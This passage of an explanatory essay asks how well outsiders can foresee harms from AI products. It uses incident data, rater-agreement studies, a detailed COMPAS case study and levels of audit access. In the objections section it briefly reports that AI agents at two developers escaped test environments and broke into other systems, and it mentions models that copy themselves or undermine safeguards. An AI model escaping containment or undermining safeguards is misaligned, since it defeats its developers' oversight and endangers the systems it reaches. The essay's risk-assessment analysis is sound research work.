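Coverage is even harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of the harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, warns that harms are more likely to be reported if they are sudden and suit a lawsuit or a news story than if they are slow, private or widely accepted. A chatbot that tells a child to try a dangerous stunt may make the news, but one that gradually replaces a lonely teenager's friends probably won't, so an analyst who predicted the second harm would get no credit for it.

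Anyone checking a scenario against real incidents also has to decide what counts as a match. The 2026 incident in which Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised confidential emails resembled Credo AI's 2023 scenario in some steps but not others, so it could count as a hit, a miss or a partial match.

### What a fair test would involve

A fair test would use only what an analyst could have known at the time:

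1. Pick products at random from those on sale at a cutoff date, such as January 2024. Choosing products that later caused scandals would make the analysts look too good.
2. Give the analysts only documents from before that date. An AI tool that takes part must also have finished its training by then, or it may simply remember the incidents.
3. Have them state who uses the product, what fails, who gets hurt, by when, and how likely this is.
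4. Ask people who haven't seen the scenarios to search incident databases, court records and complaints for harms from those products.
5. Have two people match harms to scenarios separately. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) used this approach to match 874 incidents to kinds of failure that developers had described, working in rounds of 100 and settling disagreements after each.
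6. Compare the results with a list written by someone who knew only the type of product. If that list does just as well, reading the documents added nothing.

No published study seems to have tested how accurate outsiders' risk scenarios are for AI products. Tang and colleagues' collection of products and later incidents has some of the data needed, but they didn't check whether the earlier products had hurt anyone. Many of those products probably had too few users for a journalist to notice a failure.

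Researchers will be able to check some broader forecasts in 2031. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from each kind of AI risk would be over five years, and 214 of them completed all three rounds of questions. Because these forecasts cover whole categories of risk, even accurate ones won't show whether anyone can foresee what a particular chatbot will do.

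### Do experts write about the harms that happen?

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared developers' and researchers' concerns with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The developers' concerns came from model cards on Hugging Face, and the researchers' came from an earlier edition of the AI Risk Repository. The repository already divided its risks into seven categories, and an AI model sorted the developers' concerns and the incidents into the same seven. The figures below show the share of each source that falls into each category.

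| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control over decisions | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The other two categories are discrimination and toxic content, and failures of the system itself. They made up 81 per cent of the risks that developers mentioned and 51 per cent of incidents, so developers were worrying about real problems. But developers rarely mentioned people who use AI to hurt others. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15 per cent of incidents. In one incident, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

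These percentages measure how much attention each type of harm received, not how many incidents the scenarios covered. One good scenario about deepfake fraud could apply to a hundred incidents, and many scenarios about biased hiring could describe the same incident. The study also had no cutoff date, so researchers may have learned of some harms from the incidents themselves.

Rao and colleagues think the researchers' interest in social and economic harm is forward-looking, because such harm takes longer to appear and is less likely to make the news. That may be right, but the figures would be the same if the researchers were worrying about things that won't happen. The finding on fraud is easier to use. An analyst who has listed only the product's own mistakes should add scenarios in which a person uses the product to cheat someone.

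### Do different raters agree?

If two people give the same scenario very different probabilities, they can't both be right, so low agreement limits how accurate a typical rater can be. The seven people who rated harms for Wang and colleagues agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, even though the scale had only four levels.

Expertise doesn't necessarily make judgments of risk more reliable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental health experts rated a chatbot's replies. Their reliability on the likelihood of harm was 0.16, where 1 would mean that the ratings differed only because the replies did. Averaging the three experts' ratings raised it to 0.37. The experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes replies. Some of the disagreement came from different views of what a chatbot should do, which adding more raters would not resolve.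 For example, one expert might want it to keep talking to a suicidal user, while another might want it to give a helpline number and stop.

Narrower questions can produce much better agreement. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) examined the security of a system that lets AI agents make payments. Eight participants answered 21 set questions about each threat, and a formula turned their answers into a severity band. Any two participants reached the same band about 92 per cent of the time. This figure is not adjusted for chance agreement, which would be common if most threats fell into one band. Agreement also doesn't show that the participants correctly judged how bad an attack would be, because people who follow the same rules can all make the same mistake.

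### COMPAS: how outsiders' inferences held up

Most defendants who enter the jail in Broward County, Florida, answer a questionnaire that COMPAS uses to score their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The developer, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica got the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request. It then compared the scores of those awaiting trial with their arrests over the next two years.

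*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that the algorithm's errors differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of Black people and 23 per cent of white people had a medium or high score. Among defendants who did reoffend, 48 per cent of white people and 28 per cent of Black people had a low score.

The developer, equivant, rejected the charge of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* argues that these error rates ignore the higher rate of reoffending among Black defendants in the data, and that the score is equally accurate for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers outside the company, also disputed ProPublica's conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. ProPublica itself had found that predictions of reoffending were right about as often for Black defendants (63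 per cent) as for white ones (59 per cent).

An invented example shows how both sides' figures can be correct:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High scores | 500, of whom 300 reoffend (60%) | 200, of whom 120 reoffend (60%) |
| Low scores | 500, of whom 150 reoffend (30%) | 800, of whom 240 reoffend (30%) |
| People who don't reoffend | 550 | 640 |
| High scores among people who don't reoffend | 200 of 550 (36%) | 80 of 640 (12.5%) |

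A high score means the same thing in both groups, yet someone who doesn't reoffend is almost three times as likely to get one in group A. This happens because more people in group A reoffend, so more of them get high scores, including wrong ones. We can confirm both facts from the records, but not which matters more to a judge deciding whom to release. "Reoffend" here means being arrested again, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between the groups comes from the police.

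ProPublica's other claim was about the formula. It compared defendants with similar criminal histories, ages and later arrests, and calculated that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tested this by trying to work out the formula. They started with an equation in Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which in slightly simplified notation is:

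violent crime score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocation and education) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

The weights, w₁ to w₅, are secret, but outsiders can still test the equation. A person on their first arrest with no other risk factors should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the equation is right, these lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age.

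They formed a bent one, and so did the lowest scores on COMPAS's general scale, which covers all crimes. On that scale, each extra year of age lowered the minimum score by 0.056 points up to about 33, by 0.033 points until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. (These are raw scores, which COMPAS later converts to the 1-to-10 scale.)

ProPublica had put everyone between 25 and 45 in one group. Rudin and colleagues estimate that the minimum score falls by about 0.8 points between the ages of 26 and 44. If the Black defendants in that group were younger on average, part of the effect of age would have appeared as an effect of race in ProPublica's comparison. Rudin and colleagues removed the estimated effect of age and checked whether a defendant's race helped to predict the rest of the score. Adding race barely helped, reducing the typical error of one of their best models from 0.521 to 0.506.

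Rudin, Wang and Coker concluded that the score depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. The abstract of their earlier version (2018) left out that condition. The condition matters because a score that never uses race can still repeat a racial disparity in arrests.

Northpointe replied that the equation was a "clearly informal description" for practitioners and not a technical one, according to Rudin and colleagues' rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that the real formula does treat age differently from the guide. The company also pointed out that they had measured criminal history by charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. When they switched to arrests, the link between criminal history and the score became somewhat clearer.

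| Outsiders' inference | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants who don't reoffend get higher scores more often than white ones | The gap grew when ProPublica counted only high scores | Survived, though the two sides disagree about whether it amounts to bias |
| Race raises the score of otherwise similar defendants | Age explains much of the apparent effect | In serious doubt |
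| The effect of age is not a straight line | Northpointe called its own equation informal | Probably right |
| Criminal history has little effect on the score | The link became clearer with arrests | Weakened |
| The risk score uses 137 variables | The developer says six inputs; Rudin and colleagues later counted up to 26 questionnaire items for the violent crime score | Wrong |
| Some people's scores contain errors | Only the developer or the county could check | Unresolved |

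The whole questionnaire has 137 items. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study, explains that most of them assess a person's needs and don't affect the risk score. In one of the suspected errors, a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges got the lowest possible score for violence. A typing mistake could explain this, but so could a part of the formula that outsiders don't know about.

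The outsiders were most accurate when they could compare scores with later arrests and least accurate when they had to guess what went into the formula. Publishing the data helped others correct those guesses. Rudin and colleagues say they could find the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica had released its data and code.

### Objections to outside assessment

**Outsiders can't see what happens inside the developer.** In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. Product documents would have done little to help outsiders foresee this, because the agents were still in testing. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, October 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Reuters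 (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing.

An outsider could still have written the general scenario. Months before OpenAI's disclosure, Stelling and colleagues assessed a version of its safety policy that already listed models that copy themselves or undermine safeguards among the risks it tracked. But outsiders had no way to know which test environment was weak. Developers may not be looking very hard for surprises either, since none of the 12 companies in that assessment scored above 10 per cent for committing to look for unidentified kinds of risk. So the objection is right about the details and timing, but it doesn't show that insiders foresee everything outsiders miss.

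**Open developers look riskier because they reveal more.** If one company reports that its medical chatbot's safeguard fails in 3 per cent of tests and a rival publishes nothing, a profile that lists known failures will make the first company look worse. Public records have the same effect. ProPublica chose Broward County for its study of COMPAS partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. COMPAS became famous for bias, while many similar tools got little attention. A 2013 review of 19 such tools had found that most had been evaluated in only one or two US studies, often by their developers.

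An analyst can reduce this bias by asking the same questions about both chatbots and recording the rival's failure rate as unknown rather than zero.

Outsiders' risk scenarios are often too vague to be proved wrong, and developers write vague ones too. Rao and colleagues found model cards with warnings that a model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion". One card for a video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", which could lead to fraud, blackmail or no harm.

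The prediction "The chatbot may give bad advice" is almost certain to come true. An analyst could instead predict that, by the end of 2027, a court, regulator or newspaper will report that a customer took at least twice the correct dose of a medicine because of the pharmacy's chatbot. This could be wrong, for instance if the customer notices the mistake in time. Checking each step separately would then show that the analyst correctly predicted the chatbot's mistake but not how the customer would respond to it.

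**Assessors have their own interests.** Stelling and colleagues' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the safety policy of G42, which came third of the 12 companies it graded. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check for favouritism by comparing G42's marks with other companies'. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica was defending its own story against Northpointe, which sold COMPAS. Lowenkamp, one of the critics who sided with Northpointe, worked for the administrative office of the federal courts, which have their own risk score.

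Sherman and Eisenberg noted that developers' own assessments are no better protected against bias. Open data are a better safeguard than looking for an assessor with no stake in the result. For example, Northpointe reviewed ProPublica's data and found four people among 10,985 whose records contained overlapping dates. ProPublica admitted the error in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* and said that removing those four people would not change the results.

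### What deeper access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only ask a model questions and read its answers will miss important problems. The paper distinguishes several levels of access. The table adds public documents as the lowest level and applies each level to the pharmacy's chatbot.

| Access | What the assessor can do | What it could reveal about the chatbot |
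|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Read what the developer and others have published | A way in which an overdose could happen |
| Black box | Ask questions and read the answers | How often it gives a dangerous dose in response to those questions |
| Grey box | See some of the model's internal information, such as the probability of each word | Whether it nearly gave a dangerous dose when its answer was correct |
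| White box | Examine and change the model itself | Whether a rare question, or a small change to the model, gets past its safeguards |
| "Outside the box" | Read training data, code and internal test results | Whether the developer already knew about the problem |

White-box access lets an auditor search systematically for questions that produce harmful answers, instead of guessing them. An auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see whether it has dangerous abilities that its safeguards normally hide. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could allow this without losing their secrets, for example by having auditors work in a secure facility and legally binding them to confidentiality.

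Internal documents can be just as valuable. Rudin and colleagues needed years of court records and several assumptions to estimate how COMPAS treats age, which one page of Northpointe's specifications could have shown. Northpointe says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring. A sheriff's office could therefore check whether the man with 22 arrests got the right score, although the man himself could not check it.

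Deeper access helps least with harms that depend on what other people do. Rao and colleagues think both researchers and developers underestimate fraud because human behaviour is hard to predict. An auditor with a video model's full code could confirm that it produces realistic faces, but would still have to imagine a criminal using one to pose as an immigration official. Someone who advises new immigrants might think of that scam sooner.
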